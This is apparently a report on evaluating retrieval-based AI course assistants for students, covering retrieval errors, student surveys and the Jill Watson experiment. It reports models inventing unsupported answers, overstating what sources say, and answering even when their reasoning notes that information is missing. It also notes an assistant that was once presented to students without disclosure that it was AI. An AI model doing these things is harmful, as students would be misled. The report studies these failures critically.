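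*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes the same problem in feedback on statistics exams. It separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations that they can hardly identify. When the model added birds and fishes to a question about dogs and cats, students could see the mistake. But eight pieces of feedback treated an ordinal variable as if its categories had no order. A student still learning the difference between ordered and unordered categories would have no reason to doubt that. The study assumes that such errors do more lasting harm but did not measure this.

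In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a participant in a game theory assignment who adopted a model's incorrect answer. Even students who object may not get a correction. Liu and colleagues include a category for chatbots that fail to adjust after a student corrects them.

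Including a short glossary in every prompt fixes the misses caused by abbreviations, and takes the instructor perhaps an hour. Other misses require finding out why the search failed. CourseChat had 93 messages without a usable passage. Of these, 66 were neither deliberate refusals nor follow-ups to a quiz, and they covered 24 topics. Shapiro and Lindemann searched again using a clean statement of each concept and found evidence for 19 of the topics, so the problem there was how the software had phrased the search. The other five needed a closer look at the documents or the index.

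The team then widened the searches using only words from the students' questions, which recovered 11 of the 24 original questions without lowering the standard for a match. However, when Thakur and colleagues added query rewriting and reranking to a hybrid search, all 12 models they tested became less likely to respond that they had no answer. A builder who improves the search should therefore also rerun the unanswerable test questions to check for this effect.

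### The model supplies an answer the materials lack

Students often ask several things at once, and the materials may cover only some of them. Suppose a student asks when the midterm is, which room it is in and whether calculators are allowed. The syllabus gives the date and the calculator rule but no room. The model may answer those two parts correctly and then invent a plausible room number. A reviewer can recognise this error because the number appears in neither the retrieved passages nor the rest of the collection.

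Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested language models with three-part questions about subjects such as university admissions and visas, and supplied reference material covering one, two or all three parts. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. The rates fell to 0% and 6% when one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it did not cover.

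The instruction had no measurable downside for Haiku, but Llama failed to answer 7% of the parts it could have answered. A prompt that tells the model to refuse "if the context does not answer the question" may not be enough when the context answers only part of the question. The prompt should ask the model to decide separately for each part whether to answer.

The models still made a subtler error, stating things more definitely than the material did. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In a course, an assistant could turn "extensions are usually possible with a doctor's note" into a promise of an extension. Using a stricter model as judge, Mohammadi found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. These rates are uncertain because Mohammadi checked 30 parts by hand and agreed with the judge on only 22. Reviewers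 can look for qualifiers such as "may", "most" and "usually" that appear in the passage but not in the reply.

Liu and colleagues added six instructions, including one to preserve such qualifiers, to ten of their chatbots. They randomly assigned 200 college students, acting as each chatbot's intended users, to the original or the modified version. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original versions and 2.1% of those with the modified versions. But the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave away a full solution too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Since the researchers tested all six instructions together, the drop in incorrect content may not come from the instruction about qualifiers alone.

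If students keep asking about something the course materials leave out, the best remedy is to add the answer to the materials. This takes the instructor a few minutes per question, plus time to keep the answer up to date.

### A related passage encourages a wrong answer

Suppose a syllabus says that late homework loses 10% a day but gives no rule for late projects. When a student asks about a late project, the system will retrieve the homework passage, and the model may apply the 10% rule to the project. The log will show a real passage and a real citation, but the passage doesn't mention projects.

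Thakur and colleagues recorded a similar substitution when they asked a model about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to Minecraft after the date of the model's documents. With one round of retrieval, the model correctly responded that it lacked the answer. Further retrieval returned a passage about Magma Cubes, and the model based its answer on that instead.

In such cases, the retrieved passages are insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory passages all count as insufficient.

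Retrieval made models decline fewer questions in one study and more in another, but the studies counted different questions. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is an improvement, because the study included questions that retrieval had made answerable. Thakur and colleagues counted only unanswerable questions in the Minecraft test. One round of retrieval raised the average rate at which models acknowledged missing information from 17% to 56%, leaving 44% of cases in which they did not.

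Retrieving passages that lack the information needed to answer a question can lead to more wrong answers than retrieving none. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

A builder can add a sufficiency check, in which a model decides whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. Unlike an entailment check, which tests a draft answer, this check runs before drafting. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

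The check takes an extra request for each batch of passages, and it blocks some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even with insufficient passages, partly by guessing between two options or drawing on their training. They therefore combined the check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. For deadlines and penalties, blocking such answers does little harm, because students should not rely on lucky guesses about them.

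### Questions that need a whole chapter

Each batch of five passages that Jill Watson retrieves, at about 100 words per passage, covers at most 500 words, or about 6% of a chapter that may be 8,000 words long. The request "Summarize chapter 15" also shares few words with the chapter's content, so the best matches may be a table of contents or a reading schedule.

When a student asks for a summary of a chapter and the system retrieves only five passages, the assistant may refuse, which is inconvenient but does not mislead the student, or it may summarise the passages as if they were the whole chapter. An entailment check will not catch this error, because the passages support every sentence of the summary. Reviewers can search the logs for words such as "summarise", "overall" and "main themes", and check how many pages the passages came from.

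The simplest remedy is to detect when a request names a chapter and put that whole chapter in the prompt. This makes those replies slower and more expensive, and it requires chapter labels on the passages. Alternatively, the builder can have a model summarise every chapter and store the summaries as passages. Someone has to check each summary and replace it whenever the chapter changes.

Questions about themes that run through a whole book are harder, because they name no chapter. Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, compared ordinary embedding search with GraphRAG, a Microsoft system. GraphRAG has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a text, link them in a network and summarise each cluster. Its "global" mode answers from the summaries. A small model judged pairs of answers to 3,176 questions. For the history texts,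 these were the shares of comparisons that each system won on agreement with the reference answer, counting ties as half:

| Type of question | Embedding search | GraphRAG, global mode |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 63% | 21% |
| A section of the book | 44% | 85% |
| A theme of the whole book | 40% | 87% |

The test may favour GraphRAG because the researchers generated the thematic questions from a summary of the whole text, and GraphRAG also answers from summaries. They did not compare either system with putting the text in the prompt.

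GraphRAG also takes far more time and computation than embedding search. Preparing an average subject's texts took about 35 minutes and 4,000 requests to a language model, compared with 11 seconds and no requests. Each global answer took about 70 seconds instead of five, which is a long wait for a student in a chat window. Jain and colleagues also had a small model choose the search method for each question. This beat each method used alone in most comparisons of faithfulness, but still averaged 45 seconds per question. A course that seldom gets thematic questions can do without GraphRAG.

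### Garbled tables, formulas and figures

PDF extraction often loses the layout needed to read a table. Suppose a grading table lists each item's weight in one column and its late penalty in the next. Extraction might reduce it to "Homework 15 10 Project 40 20". When a student asks how much the project counts for, the model could answer 20%, which is the late penalty, and cite the correct page. Extraction can also drop an exponent or a minus sign from a formula, and it may keep only the caption of a figure.

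This error is hard to notice because the entailment check may repeat the misreading, so reviewers should start with replies that contain numbers and cite pages with tables. Once someone suspects the error, they can easily confirm it by comparing the stored passage with the page, because the two look nothing alike.

For the few tables that matter most, an instructor can write out each row as a sentence, such as "The project counts for 40% of the grade." This takes a few minutes per table and has to be redone whenever the table changes. For a textbook full of diagrams, storing images of the pages and using a model that can read them is more practical. This takes more storage and processing, and the builder still has to test whether the model reads the figures correctly.

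### Conflicting and outdated documents

When an instructor moves a deadline in an announcement but leaves the old date in the syllabus, the assistant's answer depends on which passage the search finds. "When is Project 2 due?" may retrieve the syllabus and "Did the Project 2 deadline change?" the announcement, so two students asking on the same day can get different dates. A reviewer can look for these conflicts by grouping similar questions in the logs and comparing the answers.

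If the search finds both the old date and the new one, the model has to choose. The builder can put each document's date in the prompt and tell the model to prefer the newest, but a newer announcement may apply only to another section of the course. A safer rule is to give both dates with their sources and send the student to the staff. A sufficiency check also helps, because contradictory passages count as insufficient, but it can't help when the search finds only the old date.

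The lasting remedy is to keep every deadline and grade weight on one page and remove them from all other documents. The whole teaching staff must keep up this habit, including anyone who mentions a due date in a recorded lecture. The builder must also update anything made from the old document. Shapiro and Lindemann note that a stored quiz question can go on citing evidence that has since changed.

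A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, a statistics course may define sample variance by dividing by n, while most textbooks divide by n − 1. The model might give the usual formula even with the course's version in its prompt. The log would then show the right passage and a reply that contradicts it. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes models as inconsistent in how they settle such conflicts. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) notes that they can err by following a misleading document or by wrongly keeping to what they learned.

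In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used real documents to correct things a model had wrong. The model accepted the corrections more often than earlier studies suggested. Those studies had used artificial documents that contradicted things the model knew correctly. Corrections were more likely to fail when the model's old answer also appeared in the document.

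Instructors could therefore state the course's rule in a separate passage that doesn't mention the alternative. "In this course, divide by n" is safer for the assistant than "Most textbooks divide by n − 1, but we divide by n." Students may find the comparison useful, though, so the instructor might keep it in the lecture notes and add the plain rule to every prompt.

### The approved source is itself wrong

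An assistant that keeps strictly to its materials will repeat their mistakes. Jain and colleagues also tested their systems on school textbooks in which other researchers had deliberately changed some facts. One book stated that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light, when they actually detect infrared. The prompt instructed the model to trust the textbook over its training, and "ultraviolet" counted as the correct answer. All the systems scored highly when they had only the relevant part of the book to search. This behaviour is useful in a course that uses its own conventions, but it also means that students will be taught a textbook's misprints.

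A model may fail to correct an error in the supplied text even when it could answer the question correctly without that text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the supplied text. When the researchers gave it three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer many of the questions without any passages. The researchers conclude that the supplied text replaces the model's knowledge instead of competing with it. The model therefore had nothing to check the text against when they introduced errors.

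This error is the hardest to find in the logs because every stage has worked as intended. The signs appear outside the logs, such as when several students make the same odd mistake in their homework or a student who knows the subject questions a reply.

A builder can look for textbook errors before the course starts by having a strong model answer a set of factual questions twice, once with the textbook and once without. The instructor then reviews the questions where the two answers differ. Many differences will be harmless, so the review takes an expert some hours. Once the instructor confirms an error, the correction belongs in the stored passage, with a note for students who open the original page.

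### Which errors stronger models reduce

A stronger model should be better at recognising that a message about a broken laptop concerns a deadline, turning a vague follow-up into a useful search and reading a messy table. It can also take in a whole chapter at once. But in the invented example at the start of this section, a model that never made a mistake when answering would raise the total only from 83% to 87%, because the remaining failures happen before the model drafts an answer.

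Progress in admitting gaps is less certain. Among the 27 models that Thakur and colleagues tested, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to recognising missing knowledge. Some recent models tended to answer that an unfamiliar item did not exist. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models declined to answer only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Their reasoning sometimes identified the missing information, but they answered anyway.

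Those tests did not restrict models to approved materials as strictly as a course assistant can. Mohammadi's results suggest that a clear instruction matters more for this error than a newer model does. Models trained specially to decline can also decline questions they could answer. After such training, one small model in the Minecraft test declined 89% of the questions it could not answer, up from 36%, but attempted only 44% of those it could have answered.

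No model can supply a room number that nobody has written down, or a new deadline that the instructor only announced aloud to the class. A stronger model may detect an error in a physics textbook, but it will probably still repeat the error if it is under a strict instruction to follow the course materials. These errors come from gaps and mistakes in the materials, so the instructor has to correct them there.

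## Judging whether learners feel supported

A course assistant can answer accurately and still leave students feeling that nobody is teaching them, and students may like an assistant that is often wrong. A builder therefore has to ask students how supported they feel, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### The Community of Inquiry framework and survey

Researchers often study teaching presence with the Community of Inquiry framework. Garrison, Anderson and Archer proposed it in *Critical Inquiry in a Text-Based Environment* for online discussions in higher education. The framework has three elements, and the paper lists words and phrases that help a researcher recognise each one in a transcript.

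Cognitive presence is the extent to which learners build understanding through reflection and discussion. *A Meta-Analysis on the Community of Inquiry* divides it into four phases: a triggering event, exploration, integration and resolution. In a programming course, a student might be puzzled by an error, look for possible causes, connect one to a concept from the lectures and fix the program. Social presence is learners' ability to come across as real people and to feel connected with each other and the instructor. Teaching presence covers course design, facilitation and direct instruction.

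*Assessing Teaching Presence in a Computer Conferencing Context* describes how to search discussion transcripts for signs of these three parts of teaching presence. Transcripts show what someone did, such as posting a deadline or correcting a mistake, while surveys show what students noticed and whom they credited.

The *Community of Inquiry Survey Instrument* has 13 statements about teaching presence, and students rate how far they agree with each.

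| Part of teaching presence | What it covers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Design and organisation | Planning the course and communicating its requirements | "The instructor clearly communicated important due dates/time frames for learning activities." |
| Facilitation | Guiding discussion and keeping students involved | "The instructor helped to keep course participants engaged and participating in productive dialogue." |
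| Direct instruction | Explaining the subject and giving feedback | "The instructor provided feedback in a timely fashion." |

The four statements on design and organisation cover the course's topics, its goals, how to take part in its activities, and due dates. All four begin with "The instructor", so a student who learned a due date from a course assistant has to decide whether the instructor communicated it.

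Maddrell, in *Community of Inquiry Framework and Learning Outcomes*, recommends treating these scores as approximations of students' attitude to the course, not as measures of achievement.

### The Jill Watson experiment

In fall 2023, Georgia Tech tested Jill Watson's effect on these perceptions in an online master's class on artificial intelligence with more than 600 students. Goel reports that the researchers randomly divided the class into two sections, one with access to Jill Watson and one without. Students in both sections could use ChatGPT. At the end of the semester, the researchers gave students the Community of Inquiry survey. They analysed four scores, combining facilitation and direct instruction into a single score.

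| Score | Difference in the section with Jill Watson |
|---|---|
| Teaching presence: design and organisation | Small, statistically significant gain |
| Teaching presence: facilitation and direct instruction | No significant difference |
| Social presence | Small, statistically significant gain |
| Cognitive presence | No significant difference |

*Does Jill Watson Increase Teaching Presence* describes its study as probably the first experiment on how such an assistant affects the three presences. Random assignment is a major strength, because students who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't. Giving both sections ChatGPT also helps, because the comparison then measures what a course assistant adds for students who already have a general chatbot.

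The experiment tested four scores, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Goel lists a p-value for each score, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With four independent tests at this threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

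The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false alarms from multiple tests by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. A gain with a p-value of 0.03 would be significant without the correction but not with it. Neither Goel's discussion of the results nor the abstract of the experiment mentions a correction, so it is worth comparing the two significant p-values with 0.0125 before relying on either gain. Two false alarms would be much less likely than one, at about 1.4% if the four tests were independent, but the scores are probably not independent, since students who enjoy a course tend to rate everything about it more highly.

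Goel gives the size of the class but does not discuss how many students completed the survey, which affects how small a difference the experiment could detect. With n respondents in each section, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of scores in a group. That would be 0.23 SD with 300 respondents in each section, or 0.32 SD with 150. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect on cognitive presence or on facilitation and direct instruction. Georgia Tech describes the results for cognitive presence as inconclusive, which is more accurate than saying that the assistant had no effect.

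For the same reason, the results do not show that Jill Watson improves organisation more than it improves facilitation. Two gains of nearly the same size could fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. To show that the effects differ, the researchers would have to compare the two gains directly.

The sections might also have differed in other ways that affected their scores, such as how active their human teaching assistants were. Goel reports that the group began similar experiments in five more classes in spring 2024. A gain in several of them would be harder to attribute to such differences.

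The version of Jill Watson that students first used had neither citations nor the low-confidence warning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether those features make students feel supported. It also can't show how students would respond to today's more fluent models.

### What a gain in design and organisation means

Georgia Tech argues that Jill Watson extends the teacher's presence. Goel counts communicating requirements as part of teaching presence, and students can ask the assistant about those requirements at any time. Its answers about assignments come from instructions the instructor wrote. Goel and colleagues also argued that an earlier version let instructors use their time and presence more effectively in large courses. Georgia Tech expects staff to have more time for complex problems if the assistant handles routine questions.

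This reasonably explains the gain in design and organisation, since planning a course is part of teaching and students benefit from the plan only if they can find out what it is. But a clear syllabus or a well-organised course website extends the teacher's presence in the same sense, so the survey result does not show that students felt more strongly that a person was teaching them.

A single statement could account for the gain. If the assistant raises agreement with the statement about due dates by 0.4 points and leaves the other three unchanged, the average for design and organisation rises by 0.1 points. Students would have found dates more easily, but they would not have thought the instructor explained the course's topics or goals any more clearly.

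Other research suggests that students can see organisation as separate from the rest of teaching. Athabasca University's *Teaching Presence Papers* summarises a study in which Kovanović and colleagues analysed survey responses from 1,487 students in five massive open online courses (MOOCs). They looked for groups of statements that students tended to rate alike and found the three presences, but a model with six groups fitted the responses better. One of the extra groups was course organisation and design. Students in a very large course may therefore find it well organised without feeling that anyone is guiding them through it.

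The experiment's other results fit this explanation but do not prove it. If students had come to see the assistant as a teacher, their ratings of facilitation and direct instruction might have risen too. But the survey statements about these also concern the instructor, and a student who got excellent explanations from Jill Watson might not credit the instructor for them. The ratings could therefore reflect either poor teaching by the assistant or good teaching that students attributed to software.

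A builder can investigate this by reporting the results for each survey statement separately. A stronger test would be to randomly assign the students in a class to use the assistant, a searchable page of dates and requirements, or neither. If the page produced the same gain as the assistant, easier access to information would probably explain the gain. Adding the statement "A member of staff noticed when I needed help" to the survey would measure support that neither the page nor the assistant could provide by itself.

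Goel's claim that this was the first chatbot shown to improve teaching presence is too broad. The experiment found a gain in only one part of teaching presence, the part to which a searchable syllabus contributes most. Students with access to the chatbot also earned slightly more A grades, but grades don't measure whether students felt taught.

### Separating satisfaction, comfort, trust and preference

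Most other studies ask students about the assistant, not the course. Students' answers can vary widely with the question, as they did in a survey reported in *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran the assistant for 14 weeks in a graduate AI programming course in South Korea in fall 2024. The assistant used GPT-4o-mini and searched slides, code files and lecture transcripts.

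The course required students to complete surveys before, during and after this period, which avoided hearing only from enthusiasts. Their answers did not affect grades. Of the 472 students who agreed to take part in the research, 235 used the assistant at least once, for a total of 3,869 question-and-answer exchanges. The averages below appear to cover only these users.

| What students rated | Expected before use | After the course | Human instructors |
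|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.54 | 3.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.51 | 4.38 |
| Appropriate style (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| Comfort compared with asking a human (−1 to +1) | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |

On the comfort question, students scored 1 if they felt more comfortable asking the assistant than a human teaching assistant, 0 if there was no difference and −1 if they felt less comfortable. The average was 0.65, so at least 65% felt more comfortable with the assistant. Yet the same students trusted human instructors' answers much more than the assistant's.

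Average helpfulness ratings rose among students with at least five exchanges but fell from 3.72 to 3.26 among those with fewer, a difference the overall average hides. Kweon and colleagues suggest that sustained use helps students recognise the assistant's value, but students who found it unhelpful may also have stopped using it. Both explanations fit the results, because students chose how much to use the assistant. Six students produced 1,154 of the exchanges, or about 30%.

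### Satisfaction and ease of use

Students usually give course assistants good ratings. In the survey by O'Regan and Kokaram at Trinity College Dublin, 36 of 43 students responded. On average, they gave 4.22 out of 5 to a statement that the assistant had benefited their learning and 4.19 to one that its answers were helpful and informative. However, students received 1% of their course grade for completing the survey, and all the statements were positive, which O'Regan and Kokaram acknowledge probably inflated agreement. A survey can reduce this problem by including negative statements, such as "The assistant often wasted my time."

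The students' comments were less enthusiastic. Eleven were positive, 14 positive with reservations, and 11 neutral or negative. In an exam where students could use the assistant, 89% felt it had improved their experience. But when asked whether open-book exams should allow it, 14 were against and 12 in favour. One student used it mainly to avoid being at a disadvantage to classmates who did. A high satisfaction score can therefore include ratings from students who would prefer that nobody had the assistant.

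Most students don't rate individual replies. *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant* reports that students marked 78% of the rated Jill Watson replies as helpful in a course on artificial intelligence, about two-thirds in a cognitive science course and 94% in an English course, though the English figure comes from only 18 ratings. These ratings are useful for finding replies to review, but they don't show how supported the class feels.

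Students may value an assistant's manner as well as its answers. *Implementing a Generative AI Chatbot Teaching Assistant in a Large‑Scale On‑Demand Course* (2026) describes a trial at Kobe University in Japan, in an introductory information literacy course with about 2,600 students. They could read the course's web pages at any time but had few opportunities to ask staff questions. In a survey, many users liked the chatbot's immediate hints and friendly tone. Some wanted direct answers, so a design that makes some students feel supported could put others off. The abstract does not include the number of survey respondents, which makes "many" hard to interpret.

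Ease of use is another common measure. In *Evaluating a GPT-4 and Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Based Conversational Agent*, Miladi, Psyché and colleagues tested an assistant for one module of a MOOC on artificial intelligence. Students at a university in Senegal had three days to complete the module. Of the 42 who started, 17 dropped out, leaving 13 with the assistant and 12 without it.

The 13 users rated the assistant on the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements that produces a score from 0 to 100. The average was 80.4, which counts as good. The statements are about matters such as whether the system is complicated or inconsistent and whether a user would need technical help, so a search engine could score just as well. The result shows that these students could use the assistant easily, but the scale doesn't measure whether it made them feel less alone in the course.

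### Comfort in asking questions

The strongest argument that assistants make students feel supported concerns questions students would otherwise keep to themselves. In the South Korean survey, 58% of students said they had held back a question from a human instructor because they felt uncomfortable, feared being a burden or worried that it might seem silly. After the course, these students had an average comfort score of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the others. They also used the assistant more, averaging 13.2 exchanges compared with 7.8.

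Kweon and colleagues compare the 3,869 exchanges with 144 recorded student-instructor interactions on the previous year's question platform. Machine-learning theory accounted for 35% of questions to the assistant, compared with 8.3% on the platform. This suggests that the assistant attracted questions that students had not asked on the platform. But a chat encourages several short follow-ups, so counting exchanges exaggerates the gap. The 3,869 exchanges belonged to 916 conversations, about six times the previous year's total rather than 27 times. The two years also had different students, some of whom may have asked questions in live classes.

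In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, Gray and Hobbs (2026) studied the same issue with Beacon, an assistant for computing students at a British university. Fifteen students used it for six set tasks based on common programming problems, nine in a two-hour workshop and six remotely. Each received a £10 voucher. The students completed questionnaires before and after the tasks, and the researchers interviewed five of them.

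Thirteen of the 15 participants agreed that Beacon made it easier to seek help privately. Fourteen thought it could particularly help students with low confidence, but only eight agreed that it reduced anxiety when they were unsure about a topic. People may find it easier to imagine a benefit for a less confident classmate than to feel it themselves. Researchers should therefore ask students about their own experience and report those answers separately from their opinions about others.

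The interviews give a clearer idea of how this comfort might work. One student who had never programmed before described some first-year questions as too embarrassing to ask. Several students described Beacon as a first step that could build their confidence before they went to a tutor. These were expectations, and Gray and Hobbs did not follow the students through a course to see whether they later contacted their tutors more often.

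The wording and length of replies can undermine this comfort. One participant pointed out that a shy student who asks about a small problem and gets a very long reply may feel even further behind. A builder can tell the language model to answer small questions briefly and offer more detail.

Students used the Trinity assistant anonymously, and one commented that it was most helpful for "loads of dumb questions". But O'Regan and Kokaram found that anonymity made it impossible to offer support to individual students. An assistant could keep conversations private by default and let students choose to send one to a member of staff.

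### Trust and preference over a person

Trust is useful only if it matches the assistant's accuracy. In the South Korean survey, students' trust rose from 3.27 to 3.51, but the researchers did not grade the assistant's answers. Students might have found the assistant more reliable than they had expected, or they might have stopped noticing its mistakes.

References can make students trust an assistant more without making them check its answers more. Thirteen of the 15 Beacon users agreed that references made them trust its answers more. Seven said they would still verify important information with lecturers or official resources, and six were neutral. Students' accounts of their checking may also differ from what they do. In Doney's earlier study at Virginia Tech, students clicked about one source link for every ten questions. A survey could instead ask students whether they checked the assistant's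 last answer about a deadline, and the assistant's builder could compare their replies with the logs.

Students who like an assistant do not necessarily prefer it to a person. When the Trinity survey asked students how often they would choose the assistant over a real tutor, from "Never" to "Always", the average answer was 2.78 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. O'Regan and Kokaram compare this with 2.7 in the MoodleBot study, where 30 students also rated the assistant's answers 4.4 for helpfulness. Beacon users also tended to see tutors as the best source of help with complicated problems.

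The Trinity question leaves out waiting time, which probably affects the answer. A student might choose the assistant at midnight because no tutor is available, but prefer a tutor if both could reply immediately. A builder could distinguish these preferences by asking questions like the following.

| What the builder wants to know | Suggested question or statement |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "The assistant's answers helped me complete my coursework." |
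| Comfort | "Did you ask the assistant anything you would not have asked a member of staff?" |
| Trust | "Did you check the assistant's last answer about a deadline or grade before acting on it?" |
| Preference | "If a tutor and the assistant could both reply within five minutes, which would you ask about a concept you didn't understand?" |
| Support from staff | "A member of staff noticed when I needed help." |

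The builder should ask the last question in classes with and without the assistant. Higher scores in the classes with the assistant would be better evidence of stronger support from teachers than any rating of the chatbot.

### Who students think is answering

Surveys after a course cannot separate the quality of help from students' beliefs about its source. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tried to separate them in an experiment with 148 adult beginners at programming, recruited online and paid. Participants followed a tutorial on making graphics with code and received feedback at four points.

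The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote all the feedback using the same prompt template. The exact words differed because each comment concerned the participant's own code. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

| Whom participants were told the feedback came from | Delay | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 seconds | 49 |
| AI | 60 seconds | 49 |
| A human teaching assistant | 60 seconds | 50 |

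Using the same delay for the last two groups was important because students normally get feedback from software much faster than from people. If the delays had differed, a difference between the groups might have come from the waiting time and not the supposed source.

Participants who believed, or at least did not reject, the claim that a human had written their feedback spent about 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial. Those who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI spent about 12 minutes. The difference was 0.61 SD, but its p-value of 0.013 narrowly missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance to correct for testing five measures.

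A more serious problem with this comparison is that the researchers excluded 23 of the 50 participants in the human-labelled group because they did not believe the label. Random assignment no longer makes groups comparable once people are removed from only one of them, since people who believe such a label may differ in other ways that affect how hard they work. Those who believed the label and those who didn't had similar ages, experience and attitudes beforehand, but with only 27 and 23 people, the researchers could have missed moderate differences.

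Participants who did not believe the label on their feedback wrote less complex code than those who knew their feedback came from AI, by 0.77 SD. About 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7–10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that a label people don't believe may be worse for motivation than an honest AI label. They call this finding exploratory because they did not control who believed the label.

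Participants' ratings did not reflect these differences in behaviour. Average helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between those who believed a human had helped them (4.44 out of 5) and those who waited equally long for AI feedback (4.21). Participants in all groups also felt about equally watched and judged. A builder who asked only whether the feedback was helpful would have missed the effect of its supposed source.

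Among participants who received AI feedback, those who waited 60 seconds for it wrote more complex programs than those who waited five seconds, by 0.55 SD, and this result did pass the stricter threshold. The delay may have given them time to think. However, two participants thought the delay was a fault, and slow replies were the most common complaint among frequent users in the South Korean course. Prompting learners to think about the problem before they read the answer might bring the same benefit with less annoyance.

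Spence, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Examining perceptions of AI versus human course assistant discussions*, compared students' reactions to human and AI course assistants on an online course's discussion board. Their experiment had four conditions, which also varied cues about who the assistant was and whether it was there to help. The measures included credibility, satisfaction with the communication and feelings towards the instructor. Students preferred a human assistant, and cues about the assistant's role as a helper also mattered. The abstract does not give the size of the preference, so it's unclear how much a course would lose by using AI.

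Both experiments suggest that human involvement has value, but they do not support disguising an assistant as a person. For most of a term in 2016, Georgia Tech did not tell students that the first Jill Watson was an AI. Students now know that chatbots can write fluent replies, and many will suspect that a supposedly human assistant is a chatbot if it answers every question within seconds. An honest name and label avoid a claim to be human that students may not believe.

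The same risk applies to instructors who use AI to draft messages and then send them under their own names. If an instructor has checked the draft, a label such as "Drafted by AI and reviewed by your instructor" would be accurate. Morris and Maes suggest testing whether this kind of label keeps some of the benefit of human involvement. Researchers have not yet shown that it motivates students, but it is a sensible choice because it is honest.

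### Whether learners want other people

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objects that learners want other people. His objection applies even if an assistant's answers are perfect, because they do not give a student a classmate to work with or a teacher who remembers them.

In *Exploring the Community of Inquiry in Online Computing Education*, Wang and Brown (2026) surveyed 86 students who had taken online computing courses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated these courses 3.75 for cognitive presence and 3.74 for teaching presence, but only 2.99 for social presence. They expected AI to provide quick explanations and reduce the pressure of asking questions. They were less convinced that it could create social connections, because it offers little emotional connection and no body language. The students were commenting on what AI might do in a course rather than on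 a particular assistant.

Georgia Tech's small gain in social presence seems to conflict with these doubts. Wang and Brown list emotional expression, open communication and group cohesion as parts of social presence, and the gain may reflect only some of them. Asking Jill Watson questions in private might have made students more comfortable communicating online without bringing them closer to each other. Alternatively, some students might have felt connected to the assistant itself. Separate results for each statement would help show which explanation is right, since the overall score can't.

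Some students treat an assistant as more than a reference tool. A language model classified 13% of the South Korean conversations as containing greetings, thanks, humour or similar social remarks. Students who made such remarks averaged 27.8 exchanges, compared with 11.4 for those who did not. However, students who use an assistant more often also have more chances to thank it, and thanking it does not mean they regard it as company.

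Other evidence suggests that social contact matters less to some online students than Downes's objection implies. Díaz, Swan and colleagues (2010) asked students to rate how important each statement in the Community of Inquiry survey was and how well their course met it. Of the survey's three groups of statements, students rated those about social presence least important. Some adults choose online courses to fit study around work and family, and they may want a quick answer more than a conversation.

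Downes's objection is therefore strongest when an assistant replaces classmates and teachers, and weaker when it answers questions about due dates or explains a concept that a student is too embarrassed to raise in class. In Wang and Brown's survey, emotional expression and group cohesion were among the weakest parts of existing online courses. An instructor who wants to improve them would do better to set up a study group or hold a live discussion than to give the chatbot a friendlier tone.

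## Judging effects on learning and on contact with the course

Students may feel well supported by an assistant but learn no more than they would have without it. They may also learn just as much but post less in the forum and ask staff fewer questions. Surveys can't show whether either has happened, so researchers compare exam scores, grades and activity records for students with and without an assistant. Some of the randomised trials of 2025 and 2026 found losses, some found gains and some found no difference.

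### Why trials assign students at random

Differences between students who choose to use an assistant and those who don't can make it look effective when it isn't. In a hypothetical class of 100, 40 keen students average 80% on the exam, the other 60 average 65%, and the assistant has no effect on anyone. If 30 of the keen students and 15 of the others use it, users average 75% and non-users about 68%, so the assistant appears to add about seven points.

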